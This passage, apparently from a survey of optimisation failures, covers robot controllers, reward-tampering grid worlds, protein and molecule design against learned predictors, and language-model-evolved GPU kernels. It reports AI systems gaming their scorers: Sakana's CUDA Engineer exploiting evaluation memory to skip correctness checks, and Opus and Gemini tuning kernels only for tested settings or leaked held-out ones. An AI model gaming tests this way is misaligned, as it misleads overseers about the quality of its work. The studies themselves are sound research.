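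Mouret and colleagues ran the search for 200 generations with 40 controllers in each. Every 20 generations, they took the controller that differed most from the others and tested it on the robot, making about ten real trials in total. At the end, they chose the controller with the longest simulated walk among those whose predicted match was good enough.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the resulting controller walked 8 per cent less far in simulation than one found by a search that used the simulator alone (1.19 m against 1.29 m), but more than two and a half times as far in reality (1.09 m against 0.41 m).

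Mouret and colleagues also compared their approach with other ways of using a similar number of real trials. They ran a small search entirely on the robot, with 20 trials. They also evolved a controller in simulation and then adjusted it in ten steps on the robot, which improved it, but it still performed much worse than theirs. Surrogate models that predicted the real walking distance directly did not significantly improve on the small search. They argue that predicting distance amounts to learning the robot's physics from a few trials, whereas a simple rule may be enough to recognise a bad simulation. For example, if simulated robots sometimes bounce off the ground unrealistically, a program can learn to classify the simulation as unreliable for any controller that lifts the body above a certain height.

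The search did not find the best possible controller, which walks about 1,500 mm in reality, because it avoids regions where the simulator is inaccurate, even if good controllers exist there. The test was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. The predicted match is itself a proxy, so a search that favours high predictions will tend to pick controllers whose match is overestimated. Testing controllers during the search reduces this error, because the new measurements come from the promising regions the population moves towards. One more run on the robot will show whether the final controller works.

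### Keeping many different solutions

All of these remedies try to improve the score. Another approach is to have the search return many different solutions, in the hope that some will be sound even if the highest scorer is an exploit. An experiment tested this with four evolutionary algorithms on two small grid worlds that allowed reward tampering, meaning that the controller could change how the program calculated its reward or what information the calculation used.

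In the "rocks and diamonds" world, the controller earned a point at each time step for every diamond in a goal area and lost a point for every rock there. Stepping on one square reversed the sign for rocks, so that pushing them into the goal earned points. Another square did the same for diamonds. In the "tomato watering" world, the controller watered plants by walking over them and earned points for every plant that looked watered. One square made all the plants look watered, whatever their state. A separate safety score, hidden from the algorithms, measured how well each controller did the intended task.

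All four algorithms evolved neural network controllers. NEAT selected for reward alone. Novelty search ignored the reward and selected for behaviour unlike that of the rest of the population. Novelty search with local competition selected for both, but compared rewards only among controllers that behaved alike. MAP-Elites divided the possible behaviours into cells and kept the controller with the highest reward in each.

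The last three algorithms need a description of behaviour, and the experimenters tried an expert description, which used knowledge of the task, and a generic one, which did not. The expert description was the final position of each object for rocks and diamonds, and the numbers of plants watered and squares visited for tomatoes. The generic description was the list of the controller's 100 moves or, for MAP-Elites, how often the controller moved in each direction. The experimenters ran each algorithm ten times, with a million evaluations per run.

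| Algorithm | Rocks, expert description | Rocks, generic description | Tomatoes, expert description | Tomatoes, generic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | intended solution in all runs | failed | below human level | failed |
| Novelty with local competition | intended solution in all runs | intended solution in many runs | close to human level | every final controller tampered |
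| MAP-Elites | intended solution in all runs | intended solution in many runs | close to human level | no high safety scores |

NEAT, which used no description, kept no controller with a high safety score in either world.

Human expertise mattered most where tampering was easy. To tamper in the tomato world, a controller only had to reach one square and stay there. Thousands of move sequences lead to that square, so a population could look diverse by the generic description even if every member tampered. In the other world, profitable tampering took more steps than the intended task, and the generic description was often good enough. Even with the expert descriptions, the number of tampering controllers in the tomato world kept growing throughout the runs.

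### Recognising the sound one

A diverse population is useful only if somebody can pick a sound solution out of it. The experimenters did this by ranking the final controllers by reward and taking the highest-ranked one that did not tamper. This found a safe controller that performed well in every population they tried, with far less computation than a new search. But they identified tampering by comparing the reward with the hidden safety score, and a designer who had such a score could have used it in the search from the start. The experiment showed that sound solutions can survive in a diverse population, but it did not test whether people can recognise them.

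How hard it is to spot a high-scoring failure depends on the task. Anyone who watched Krcah's creatures could see that they weren't jumping. Lehman and colleagues describe a harder case, a search for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The experimenters were delighted with the high scores and didn't see the problem until an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept the layouts.

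Reviewers who reject any design that looks wrong can also discard valid ones. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for routing signals that seemed too small to be correct, and he assumed that it exploited a bug in the scorer. His team tested it on every input, which was possible only because the number of inputs was limited, and it was right each time. The set could be so small because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated the rules.

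Searching for diverse designs worked well for a six-legged robot. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in a simulator to collect thousands of gaits that used the legs in different proportions. They expected the category for gaits in which no foot touches the ground to stay empty, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. When the real robot broke a leg, it tried gaits from the collection and in under two minutes found one that worked. No person had to judge the gaits, because a few seconds of walking is enough to measure whether one works.

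## Proteins and molecules optimised against learned predictors

Testing a new protein or drug molecule means making it and measuring it in a laboratory, which is too slow and expensive to do for every candidate in a long search. Designers therefore fit a predictor, usually a machine-learning model, to measurements of existing molecules and let the search optimise the prediction. The reliability of every score then depends on how accurate the predictor is for molecules unlike those it was fitted to.

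### Why search finds a predictor's errors

A predictor is fitted to have small errors on its training data, and a test on randomly held-out examples measures its accuracy only on molecules of the same kind. Because the predictor can also score any other candidate, a search for the highest score tends to leave the region where the training data kept its errors small, as it did with the aerofoils.

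Green fluorescent protein (GFP), which makes a jellyfish glow, is a common test case because its brightness is easy to measure. It is a chain of about 250 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, so there are about 20²⁵⁰ possible sequences. *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* (Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues, 2022) lists 51,715 measured variants of the jellyfish protein, with an average of about four mutations each.

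Mutations interact, so the roughly 5,000 measurements needed to cover every single mutation are not enough to predict every variant. In 21 per cent of the jellyfish variants, brightness differs at least twofold from the sum of the separate effects, and in 12 per cent it differs at least tenfold. Many mutations that are harmless alone stop the protein from glowing when combined, and half of the variants with about four mutations no longer glow.

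A simple additive predictor shows how large the resulting error can become. Brightness in these data is on a logarithmic scale, and the unmutated protein averages 3.72 with a standard deviation of 0.082. Suppose 1,000 mutations have no effect, and someone measures each of them once with noise of that standard deviation. The ten highest estimates will each show a gain of about 0.22 by chance. A search that combines those ten mutations gets a predicted brightness of about 5.9, but the real brightness is still 3.72. This is the optimiser's curse, multiplied by ten because the predictor adds up the errors. If the mutations also interact badly, the real brightness drops while the prediction stays the same.

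### A predicted brightness of 5.6 and a measured one of 2.9

In an experiment published in August 2026, a search for brighter GFP variants optimised sequences against a predictor that stayed fixed throughout. The predicted fluorescence of the selected sequences rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

These figures are base-10 logarithms, so a difference of one means a tenfold difference in brightness. A score of 5.6 would make the protein about 76 times as bright as the unmutated one, but a score of 2.9 makes it only about 15 per cent as bright. The prediction was therefore too high by a factor of about 500. The selected proteins still fluoresced visibly by the standard of Arcadia Science (2025), which worked with the same GFP data and set the threshold at 2.5.

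The predicted score alone should have raised suspicion, because it was 23 standard deviations above the unmutated protein's. Capping the score at a plausible value, as the ST5 group did with gain, would not reveal that a protein with a predicted brightness of 4 is actually dim.

The brightness values in the GFP data come from sorting bacteria. Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues describe how they measured three related proteins, using a procedure close to the one used earlier for the jellyfish protein. They copied each gene with random errors, tagged each copy with a DNA barcode, and put the copies into bacteria. They also joined each GFP variant to a red fluorescent protein, which showed how much of the joined protein a cell was making. A machine sorted cells of similar redness by how green they were. The researchers then read the barcodes in each group and estimated each variant's brightness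 from how its cells were distributed among the groups.

The brightness estimates also contain errors. In the jellyfish protein data, most variants had only one barcode, so there was no second reading to compare. Of 839 variants with a mutation known to abolish fluorescence, the procedure recorded two as bright. At that rate, about 60 of 25,000 dark variants would be recorded as bright and wrongly labelled as successes in a predictor's training data.

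A table of past measurements also limits what anyone can check without a laboratory. The designer can look up the brightness of a listed variant, but for a new sequence somebody has to make the protein and measure it, or estimate its brightness with a second model. If the "measured" brightness comes from a second model, a gap between it and the predicted brightness shows that two predictors disagree, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory measurement showing that the protein is dim.

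### Predictors that the search never sees

Drug designers face the same problem with small molecules. Renz and colleagues (2019) tested for it by fitting several predictors of the same property, optimising molecules against one, and only monitoring the others. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes this experiment and reports a repeat of it.

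Renz and colleagues used three public data sets, each recording which molecules are active against a protein that drugs target. The sets for the proteins EGFR and DRD2 each had 842 molecules, of which 40 and 59 were active. The set for JAK2 had 667 molecules, of which 140 were active. They split each set at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, and fitted three predictors:

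- the optimisation model, fitted to the first half, whose score guides the search
- the model control, fitted to the same half with a different random seed
- the data control, fitted to the second half.

All three were random forests, collections of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of trees that classify the molecule as active. When the optimisation score is high, a low model-control score would suggest a quirk of one particular forest, and a low data-control score would suggest a quirk of the molecules in the first half.

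Three search methods then designed molecules: a genetic algorithm, a neural network that repeatedly retrained on its own best outputs, and a particle swarm. On all three data sets, the optimisation score rose, while the two control scores lagged and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting the optimisation model, and suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. This method requires reserving half the data for the control, which for EGFR leaves about 20 active molecules for fitting the predictor that guides the search.

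### How much of the gap was there before the search

Langevin and colleagues replied that Renz and colleagues had not checked whether the three predictors agreed in the first place. Forests can have similar overall accuracy and still disagree about which molecules deserve the highest scores. The molecules that one predictor rates highest will then score lower on another, even if they come from an ordinary chemical collection and no search has taken place.

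To measure this disagreement, they held out a tenth of each data set before fitting anything. Few of the held-out molecules had high scores, so they added about ten times as many close variants of the held-out molecules. They didn't need to know whether the variants were active, because they were only comparing predictions. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the data-control score differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, even molecules with an optimisation score between 0.5 and 0.6 had a data-control score below 0.2.

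They used these figures to work out what the control scores should look like if the search were doing nothing wrong. If Pₜ(s) is the share of molecules with optimisation score s at step t of the search, the expected distribution of control scores c is

Pₜ(c) = Σₛ P(c | s) · Pₜ(s)

where P(c | s) comes from the held-out molecules. In a made-up case, suppose that ordinary molecules with an optimisation score of 0.3 have an average control score of 0.15, and those with 0.5 have 0.2. A search that moves all its molecules from 0.3 to 0.5 should raise the control score from 0.15 to 0.2. The gap doubles from 0.15 to 0.3 without any exploit.

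From this distribution, Langevin and colleagues computed the range that should contain 95 per cent of control scores at each step, and the observed control scores never fell below it. They conclude in one place that the gap can be explained without any fault in the search, and in another that exploitation remains possible. The evidence supports only the second, more cautious conclusion. The range describes individual molecules, while the observed curves are averages, and an average can lie well below its expected value and still be within so wide a range. The comparison also has no data for scores above the highest in the held-out set, where an exploit would be most likely.

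In a second, more direct test, they built two tasks in which the predictors agreed from the start. One used 173 chemically similar molecules tested against the enzyme ALDH1. They paired the most similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half of the data. The other used the JAK2 data with forests of 200 trees instead of 100, and with at least three molecules in every final branch instead of one. The control scores now stayed close to the optimisation score throughout the search.

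That result shows that a large gap is avoidable, but not which change prevented it. Renz and colleagues started their searches from a random sample of a general chemical database. Langevin and colleagues started theirs from the held-out molecules, which resembled the training data, and this is itself a precaution against exploitation.

### What a control model can and cannot show

A control model can reveal that a high score depends on one predictor, but not that the molecule is inactive, since the control may be the predictor that is wrong. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence that a molecule is active, because the forests in these experiments all used the same description of a molecule, a list of 1,024 yes-or-no entries recording which small fragments it contains. None of their predictions can account for anything the list omits.

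On the repaired tasks, even where the control scores kept up, the neural network designed molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains of sulphur-sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues considered useless as drugs. The control scores didn't reflect these problems because nobody had fitted the control models to predict whether a molecule was stable or possible to make. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a recent review, lists unstable but formally valid structures among the common failures, along with high predicted scores that reflect a predictor's bias instead of biological activity.

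Adding a score for ease of manufacture may only give the search another proxy. Many such scores are rules of thumb based on familiar molecules. *Directly optimizing for synthesizability in generative molecular design using retrosynthesis models* reports that these scores can mislead when the search moves to unfamiliar molecules, and that relying on them too heavily can make the search miss promising areas of chemistry. The paper tests an alternative, scoring each molecule with software that looks for a sequence of reactions to make it.

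### Penalising uncertainty

One way to discourage exploits is to lower a candidate's score when the predictor is unsure of it. The designer fits several predictors and replaces the prediction with

score(x) = μ(x) − κ · σ(x)

where μ(x) is their average prediction for candidate x, σ(x) is the standard deviation of their predictions, and κ sets how strongly disagreement counts.

Suppose that one GFP variant has an average prediction of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 5.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If each variant's score is its average minus κ standard deviations, the second scores higher when κ is 1 (4.6 to 3.9), but the first scores higher when κ is 2 (3.8 to 3.6). The right κ depends on how large the real errors are for the candidates the search will find, and the original data contain few such candidates.

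The penalty also fails when the predictors share an error. In the experiments by Langevin and colleagues, the gap between the optimisation model and the forest fitted to the other half of the data grew as the scores rose, but the gap between two forests fitted to the same half with different seeds did not. Measuring disagreement between seeds would therefore have missed most of the problem. Fitting each predictor to a different sample of the data is better, but it still misses errors caused by a flaw in the whole data set or in the molecular representation the predictors share.

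Bayesian optimisation also combines a prediction with its uncertainty, but often adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. This makes sense when the designer is about to measure the candidate, because testing an uncertain prediction will improve the predictor. Subtracting makes more sense when the candidate is the final answer, since the uncertainty is then only a risk.

### Conservative objective models

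Often the designer has a fixed set of measurements and cannot make more before choosing a design. Researchers call this problem offline model-based optimisation. Trabucco and colleagues (2021) proposed conservative objective models, which address it by correcting the predictor during fitting instead of correcting its scores afterwards.

Ordinary fitting minimises the squared error on the training data. A conservative model f adds a term for the candidates that a search would find:

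loss = ½ · E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (E_search[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)])

Here y is the measured value of x, E_data is an average over the training data, and E_search is an average over candidates found by a short search on the current version of f. The second term lowers predictions for those candidates and raises them for the training data. Fitting and searching alternate, so when the search finds a new region where f is too high, the next round of fitting lowers the predictions there.

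The effect is easiest to see if f can take any value at each candidate independently. Suppose that a candidate makes up a share p of the training data and a share q of what the search finds. Its contribution to the loss is

½ · p · (f − y)² + α · (q − p) · f

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p · (f − y) + α · (q − p) = 0, and so

f = y − α · (q/p − 1)

When α is 0.5, the prediction is 1.0 below the measured value for a candidate that is three times as common in the search as in the data, and 0.5 above it for a candidate that the search never visits. If a candidate is absent from the data, p is zero and the formula sets no lower limit on its prediction. In practice, the fall is limited because a neural network cannot change one prediction without changing those for nearby candidates, and because the designer limits the strength of the penalty.

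The resulting predictor is deliberately pessimistic, so its scores are poor forecasts of what a design will achieve. Like κ, the weight α is hard to set without new measurements. If α is too small, the search can still exploit the predictor's errors, and if it is too large, the search returns something close to the best design already in the data.

Trabucco and colleagues reported that their method outperformed several earlier ones on tasks that included protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials. A simulator can score a new robot shape, but for proteins and superconductors, benchmarks of this kind have used a second learned model in place of laboratory tests. That makes comparisons cheap and repeatable, but a design can score well because both models overrate it. Success on such a benchmark shows that a method resists exploiting the model it optimises against, but doesn't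 show whether its designs would work in the laboratory.

### Staying near the data

A simpler precaution is to keep the search close to the training data. The designer maximises the predicted score f(x) subject to d(x) ≤ r, where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training example and r is a limit. For a protein, the distance can be the number of amino acids that differ. A softer version maximises f(x) − λ · d(x), which allows more distant candidates if their predicted scores are high enough to offset the penalty λ · d(x).

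A search limited to a few mutations can still cover a huge number of candidates. If GFP is taken to be 250 amino acids long, it has 4,750 variants with one mutation, about 11 million with two and about 20 trillion with four. The 51,715 measured variants cover only a tiny fraction of these. A limit of four mutations therefore reduces the room for error, but the search can still reach candidates that differ from the measured ones in relevant ways.

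Predictions are more likely to be wrong further from the training data, but a strict limit on that distance can exclude good designs. Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues fitted models to their GFP data, used them to design new variants, and then made and tested those variants. Almost all the training variants differed from a natural protein by less than 3 per cent of the sequence, yet some designs that differed by up to 20 per cent fluoresced.

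Their results also show that accuracy depends on the protein as well as on distance. They designed variants of three natural proteins, and the predictions were more accurate for proteins that mutations easily break. For the most fragile of the three, half of the variants stopped working at about three mutations, and 21 per cent of the designs were at least ten times dimmer than the sum of their separate mutations implied. For the sturdiest, half stopped working at about six mutations, and 64 per cent of the designs were at least that much dimmer. This is probably because the data for a sturdy protein contain few failures, so the predictor has few examples of combinations that break it. Adding more successful variants to the training data would not supply such examples.

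*How far can you go?*, a review of attempts to predict protein activity beyond the measured variants, argues that it is too pessimistic to assume mutations act independently, because two mutations that are each harmful can be beneficial together. Under that assumption, if half of all single mutations are harmful, only one in 1,024 combinations of ten mutations avoids every harmful one. A predictor fitted mainly to single mutations would miss the beneficial pairs, so the interactions that create exploits also cause good designs to be overlooked.

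### New measurements in rounds

The most direct remedy is to measure a batch of the search's highest-scoring candidates and refit the predictor before searching again, much as Bayesian optimisation does. A sequence with a predicted brightness of 5.6 and a measured one of 2.9 then becomes a training example of the kind the original data lacked. A single new result may barely change a model fitted to 51,715 old ones, so the designer may need to measure many similar sequences or give the new results more weight.

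The August 2026 work tested an elaborate form of this method. A language model wrote both the candidate programs and the scorers, short programs that predicted a candidate's result with little compute. The five tasks were charging a battery, managing a network queue, laying out an optical component, running a chemical reactor and restocking perishable goods. For each task, a slow, detailed simulator provided the reference result.

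The system uses its predictions only to decide which candidates to send to the simulator. It ranks each candidate x by

a(x) = w₁ · p(x) · s(x) + w₂ · p(x) · σ(x) + w₃ · n(x)

where p(x) is the predicted probability that the candidate is valid, s(x) its predicted quality, σ(x) the uncertainty, n(x) its novelty compared with earlier candidates, and the w's are weights. Once the simulator returns a result, the system discards the prediction. Only candidates with valid simulator results can become parents, so an overrated candidate wastes one simulation but has no descendants. The system also regularly sends the simulator some candidates without ranking them, because otherwise it would never discover a good design that all the scorers underrate.

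The table compares it with a search that used the same simulator but no low-compute scorers, and lists how many simulations each needed to reach 99 per cent of the second search's final improvement.

| Task | Without cheap scorers | With updated scorers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Network queue | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Optical component | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
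| Perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

During the search, the scorers were refitted and also rewritten by the language model. To test what the rewriting contributed, the researchers fitted an original scorer and a rewritten one to the same results, then had both rank 40 later candidates. On a scale where 1 means that the predicted top three are right and in the right order, the score rose from 0.69 with the original scorer to 0.97 with the rewritten one for the battery, from 0 to 0.69 for the network and from 0.61 to 0.92 for the optical component. The rewriting had added separate terms to the battery scorer for peak temperature and two kinds of chemical damage. Since both scorers had the same data, the improvement came from a better description of the candidates.

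A conventional surrogate with a poorer description of each program did much worse. It used a general-purpose numerical summary of the program's code and estimated the uncertainty of its predictions. It also received new simulator results during the search, but new measurements don't fix a predictor that can't tell good candidates from bad ones. In four of the five tasks, the search with this surrogate ended up behind the search with no surrogate.

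Each method had only three runs per task. The improved scorers also took more computation, since the system used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language model tokens (the units of text it processes) per simulation as the plain search. With a weaker language model, the system trailed the plain search on average during the battery task and overtook it only by the end. All the reference results came from simulators, so the figures do not show how many laboratory experiments the method would save for a protein.

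Measuring in rounds removes the predictor's error from the final score, but it makes the measurement part of the search. If the simulator or laboratory test is faulty, the search will now select designs that benefit from the fault, as happened with Ofria's copying-rate test. Because of the optimiser's curse, a designer would also need to remake and remeasure the winning protein before relying on its brightness.

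## GPU programs evolved by language models

Unlike a protein, a program can be scored without a learned predictor, because anyone can run it, time it and compare its output with the right answer in a few minutes. The score is a real measurement, but it covers only the tested inputs and is correct only if the testing code works. Searches for faster GPU programs have had problems with both limited test inputs and faulty testing code.

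### Kernels, and a language model as the source of variation

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once, and a kernel is a program that runs on it. A neural network runs as a long series of kernels, each doing one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most researchers write their networks in PyTorch, a Python library that calls ready-made kernels. A kernel written specially for one operation can be faster, but few engineers are good at writing them. Engineers write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, an extension of C++. A kernel's speed depends on how it divides the work among threads (copies of the program that run in parallel) and how often each thread fetches numbers from slower memory.

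Random mutation works badly on source code because most random changes stop a program from running. A language model can instead read the current kernel, its timings and any error messages, and write a new version. Many more of these versions work than with random mutation, though the search still uses scores to choose which versions to keep.

A language model can also find different exploits. It can combine several settings in one step if the task description or the existing code suggests them, even when no single setting raises the score on its own.

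### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to evolve CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Language models first translated a PyTorch operation into a working CUDA kernel. The system then showed them up to five correct earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. It compared each proposal's output with PyTorch's and timed the proposals that matched.

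The tasks came from KernelBench, a public collection of 250 PyTorch operations. Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. In its announcement, the company emphasised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

When outsiders re-ran some of the published kernels, one with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and that it could also exploit flaws in the tasks. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the statement, in which the company apologised and promised to revise its results. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, *Sakana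 CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, the chief executive now expected gains of 10 to 100 per cent, or at most a doubling of speed.

In *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, describes a memory fault of this kind. The scorer runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in a block of memory. It then runs the candidate kernel and reads the candidate's output from the same block. A kernel that does nothing leaves the right answer in place, so the scorer marks it correct. It also finishes almost instantly, so the scorer records an enormous speed-up.

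Halfacree reports that Sakana AI had found a similar exploit before the announcement and had thrown out some early results because kernels were reusing the results of an earlier PyTorch run. The scorer could still be exploited after that fix, just as Krcah's second scoring rule for jumping creatures had a loophole like the first.

The exploits affected the headline figures much more than the median. The search already selects for high measured speed-ups, and a company that advertises its best results from 250 tasks selects for them again, so the largest speed-ups are the most likely to be false.

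### The rebuilt benchmark

In September 2025 the company published a revised system and a new benchmark, which Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran the revised system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks that kernels could exploit, the average fell to 1.49 times.

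Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and even a very small number of these can distort an average. If 98 out of 100 kernels had an average speed-up of 1.49 times and the other two had false speed-ups of 80 times, the overall average would be 3.06 times.

In many of the flawed tasks, the operation itself was the problem. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists faults found by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One task took the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive fractions that add up to 1. The mean of those fractions is always 1/n, so a kernel can skip the calculation and return 1/n. No further test would catch this, because the answer is right for every input, but the speed-up does not show how well the system writes kernels for useful operations.

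The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels with different input sizes and starting values and measures their running time in several ways. On its tasks, the system's kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Lange and colleagues also had language models look for incorrect kernels before the system ran them on a GPU. These checkers were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time on sets of 30 kernels, half of which were correct. The checkers can save GPU time, but they are too unreliable to replace running the kernels.

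The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing each result with what the hardware can physically do. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is shorter, it has not done the full multiplication. This check does not depend on the testing code, but it can only catch impossible speeds. A false doubling of speed would pass if the original kernel took at least twice the minimum time.

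The lab also enlarged the smallest tasks. Some had taken only microseconds, most of it spent starting the kernel, so the timings barely differed between good and bad kernels. The lab warns that new exploits keep appearing even after these fixes, and advises people to inspect any kernel with a high score.

### Three models, one incumbent and a held-out configuration

A scorer with no bugs can still test too few cases. A kernel's score depends on the inputs someone chose to test, whereas a program can fully verify some mathematical constructions, including ones found by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often kernels that won on the tested cases failed on another case.

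The experiment used 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. The kernels were in Metal, Apple's GPU language. Few such kernels exist, so a language model could not simply recall a known solution. Each task came with a working but slow "seed" kernel and four configurations (combinations of problem size and other settings). The search used three, and Gallego held out the fourth.

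Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately. In each round, the model read the task description, the best kernel so far (the incumbent) and the results of its last attempt, then wrote one new kernel. The score was

S = (f₁ · f₂ · f₃)^(1/3)

where fᵢ is the kernel's speed in configuration i as a fraction of the fastest the chip could manage. A wrong answer in any of the three made the score zero. The new kernel replaced the incumbent only if it scored higher. Most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds, and only then did Gallego test the final incumbent on the held-out configuration.

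The instructions required general kernels that read their settings at run time, and nobody asked the models to exploit the test. The instructions also described how the score worked.

Of 65 searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5 per cent faster than the seed on the tested configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30 per cent), the kernel gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration or was less than 5 per cent faster there. The table gives Gallego's reasons for these failures, with one example of each. A speed-up below 1 means the kernel was slower than the seed.

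| Reason for failure | Wins | Example | Speed-up as tested | Speed-up held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only the code that the tested configurations use | 9 | Sumcheck (Opus) | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers on inputs that the search never tested | 2 | Random sampling (Opus) | 10.6 | wrong answers |
| Fitted to the statistics of the test data | 3 | Sorting points into buckets (Gemini) | 6.87 | 1.02 |
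| Benign, because the seed was already near the hardware limit | 2 | Wave equation (Opus) | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The sampling kernel had separate versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the three tested cases, and sent every other problem to the 32-dimensional version. The held-out problem had 24 dimensions, so the answers were wrong. In the other incorrect kernel, Gemini had written code for a second number system that the search never tested, and one constant in that code, about nine billion, was too large by five.

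The bucket task shows how a kernel can fit the test data without referring to any setting. In the tests, points fell evenly into the buckets, and Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to a single thread. In the held-out data, about 38 per cent of the points fell into one bucket, so one thread had to process them all while the others waited.

Averaging speeds into one score can also hide a slowdown on some grid sizes. Opus's kernel for simulating a magnet on a grid was 1.13 times as fast as the seed overall, but 0.96 times as fast on the two larger grids. It must therefore have been about 1.57 times as fast on the smallest grid (1.13³ / 0.96²). On the held-out grid, whose size was between those of the two larger ones, the kernel ran at 0.94 times the seed's speed. A weighted average of drag can favour a bad aerofoil in the same way.

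### The sumcheck kernel

Sumcheck, a procedure used in some cryptographic proofs, takes d tables of numbers as input. The kernel takes a pair of entries from each table, treats them as the heights of a straight line at t = 0 and t = 1, and extends the line to t = 2, 3, ..., d. For each value of t, it multiplies the heights of the d lines together, then adds up the products over all the pairs.

Suppose d = 2, the first table's pair is 3 and 5, and the second's is 2 and 6. The lines reach 7 and 10 at t = 2, so the three products are 3 × 2 = 6, 5 × 6 = 30 and 7 × 10 = 70. Each pair needs only these three multiplications, which the real kernel does modulo a large prime.

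All the tested configurations had d = 2. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch that does exactly these three multiplications when d is 2 and runs a general loop otherwise. In its explanation, Opus called d = 2 "the benchmark case". The held-out configuration had d = 3 and a different prime. The finished kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the seed in the tests and 0.90 times as fast in the held-out configuration, where it could not use the tuned branch.

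The instructions forbade hard-coding such settings. Opus's kernel complies with the wording because it reads d at run time and then branches on it. Gallego concludes that instructions like these do not help.

GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task was 10.1 times as fast as the seed in the tests and 4.28 times as fast in the held-out configuration, which shows that a fast general kernel was possible. A model could neglect the general part of the code because that part did not affect its score.

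A program can contain separate code for every tested case, whereas an aerofoil has one shape for all flight conditions. The program can therefore be fast in all the tested cases, without compromising between them, and slow in all others.

### The same failure with no branch

Another of Opus's kernels failed, and this one did not check any setting. It performed carry-less multiplication, which is long multiplication in binary without the carrying. Opus rewrote a small shared routine so that each thread builds a 16-entry table and then looks up partial results in it.

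In the tested configurations, each thread uses this routine three times, and the kernel was 2.10 times as fast as the seed. The held-out configuration multiplies larger numbers and uses the routine 15 times per thread. Each thread then needs more registers (small, very fast stores for numbers in use) than it has, and the overflow goes to slower memory. The kernel's answers were still correct, but it ran at 0.34 times the speed of the seed.

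Gallego recommends searching the code for branches on particular settings, which takes little effort and would have found the sumcheck kernel's shortcut before any held-out test. That search misses this kernel because nothing in the code refers to a configuration. Opus never mentioned the held-out case in its explanations over ten rounds. The kernel is readable, unlike Thompson's circuit, but to find the problem by reading it, someone would have to predict how the compiler will use registers in a configuration that nobody has run.

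It is debatable whether this counts as exploiting the test. Two language models graded the cases, and Gallego reviewed the first one's grades. Gallego grouped this case with the kernels that branch on tested settings, while the second model grouped it with those fitted to the test data. The two models agreed on 15 of 21 cases, so the division of failures into types is less certain than the total of 16.

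### How held-out settings leak

A held-out test loses its value if information about its contents reaches the search. Gallego's held-out configuration never affected which candidates survived, unlike the test that Ofria's copying programs evolved to pass, but the models received information about it in another way.

The descriptions of three cryptography tasks mistakenly revealed the held-out settings. According to one description, the held-out case of a hash function, Keccak, would use a variant called SHAKE128, and Gemini's winning kernel contained a branch for that variant. In all, four winning kernels on these tasks had special code for the held-out case. All four passed the held-out test, so Gallego counted them among the 37 successful transfers. Without them, 33 of the 53 wins, or 62 per cent, transferred.

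To test the effect of the leak, Gallego reran the three tasks with each model, once with the original description and once with the held-out settings removed from it. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning kernels contained special code for the held-out case. None of those four model-and-task pairs produced such code when the settings were removed.

The number of kernels that passed the held-out test hardly changed, going from seven out of nine to eight. In the two hashing tasks, the held-out case needed much the same computation as the tested ones, so a general kernel did well anyway. In the third task, from the encryption scheme Kyber, the held-out case needed different arithmetic. GPT-5.5's kernel for that task ran at 2.31 times the seed's speed with the leak and 0.68 times without it.

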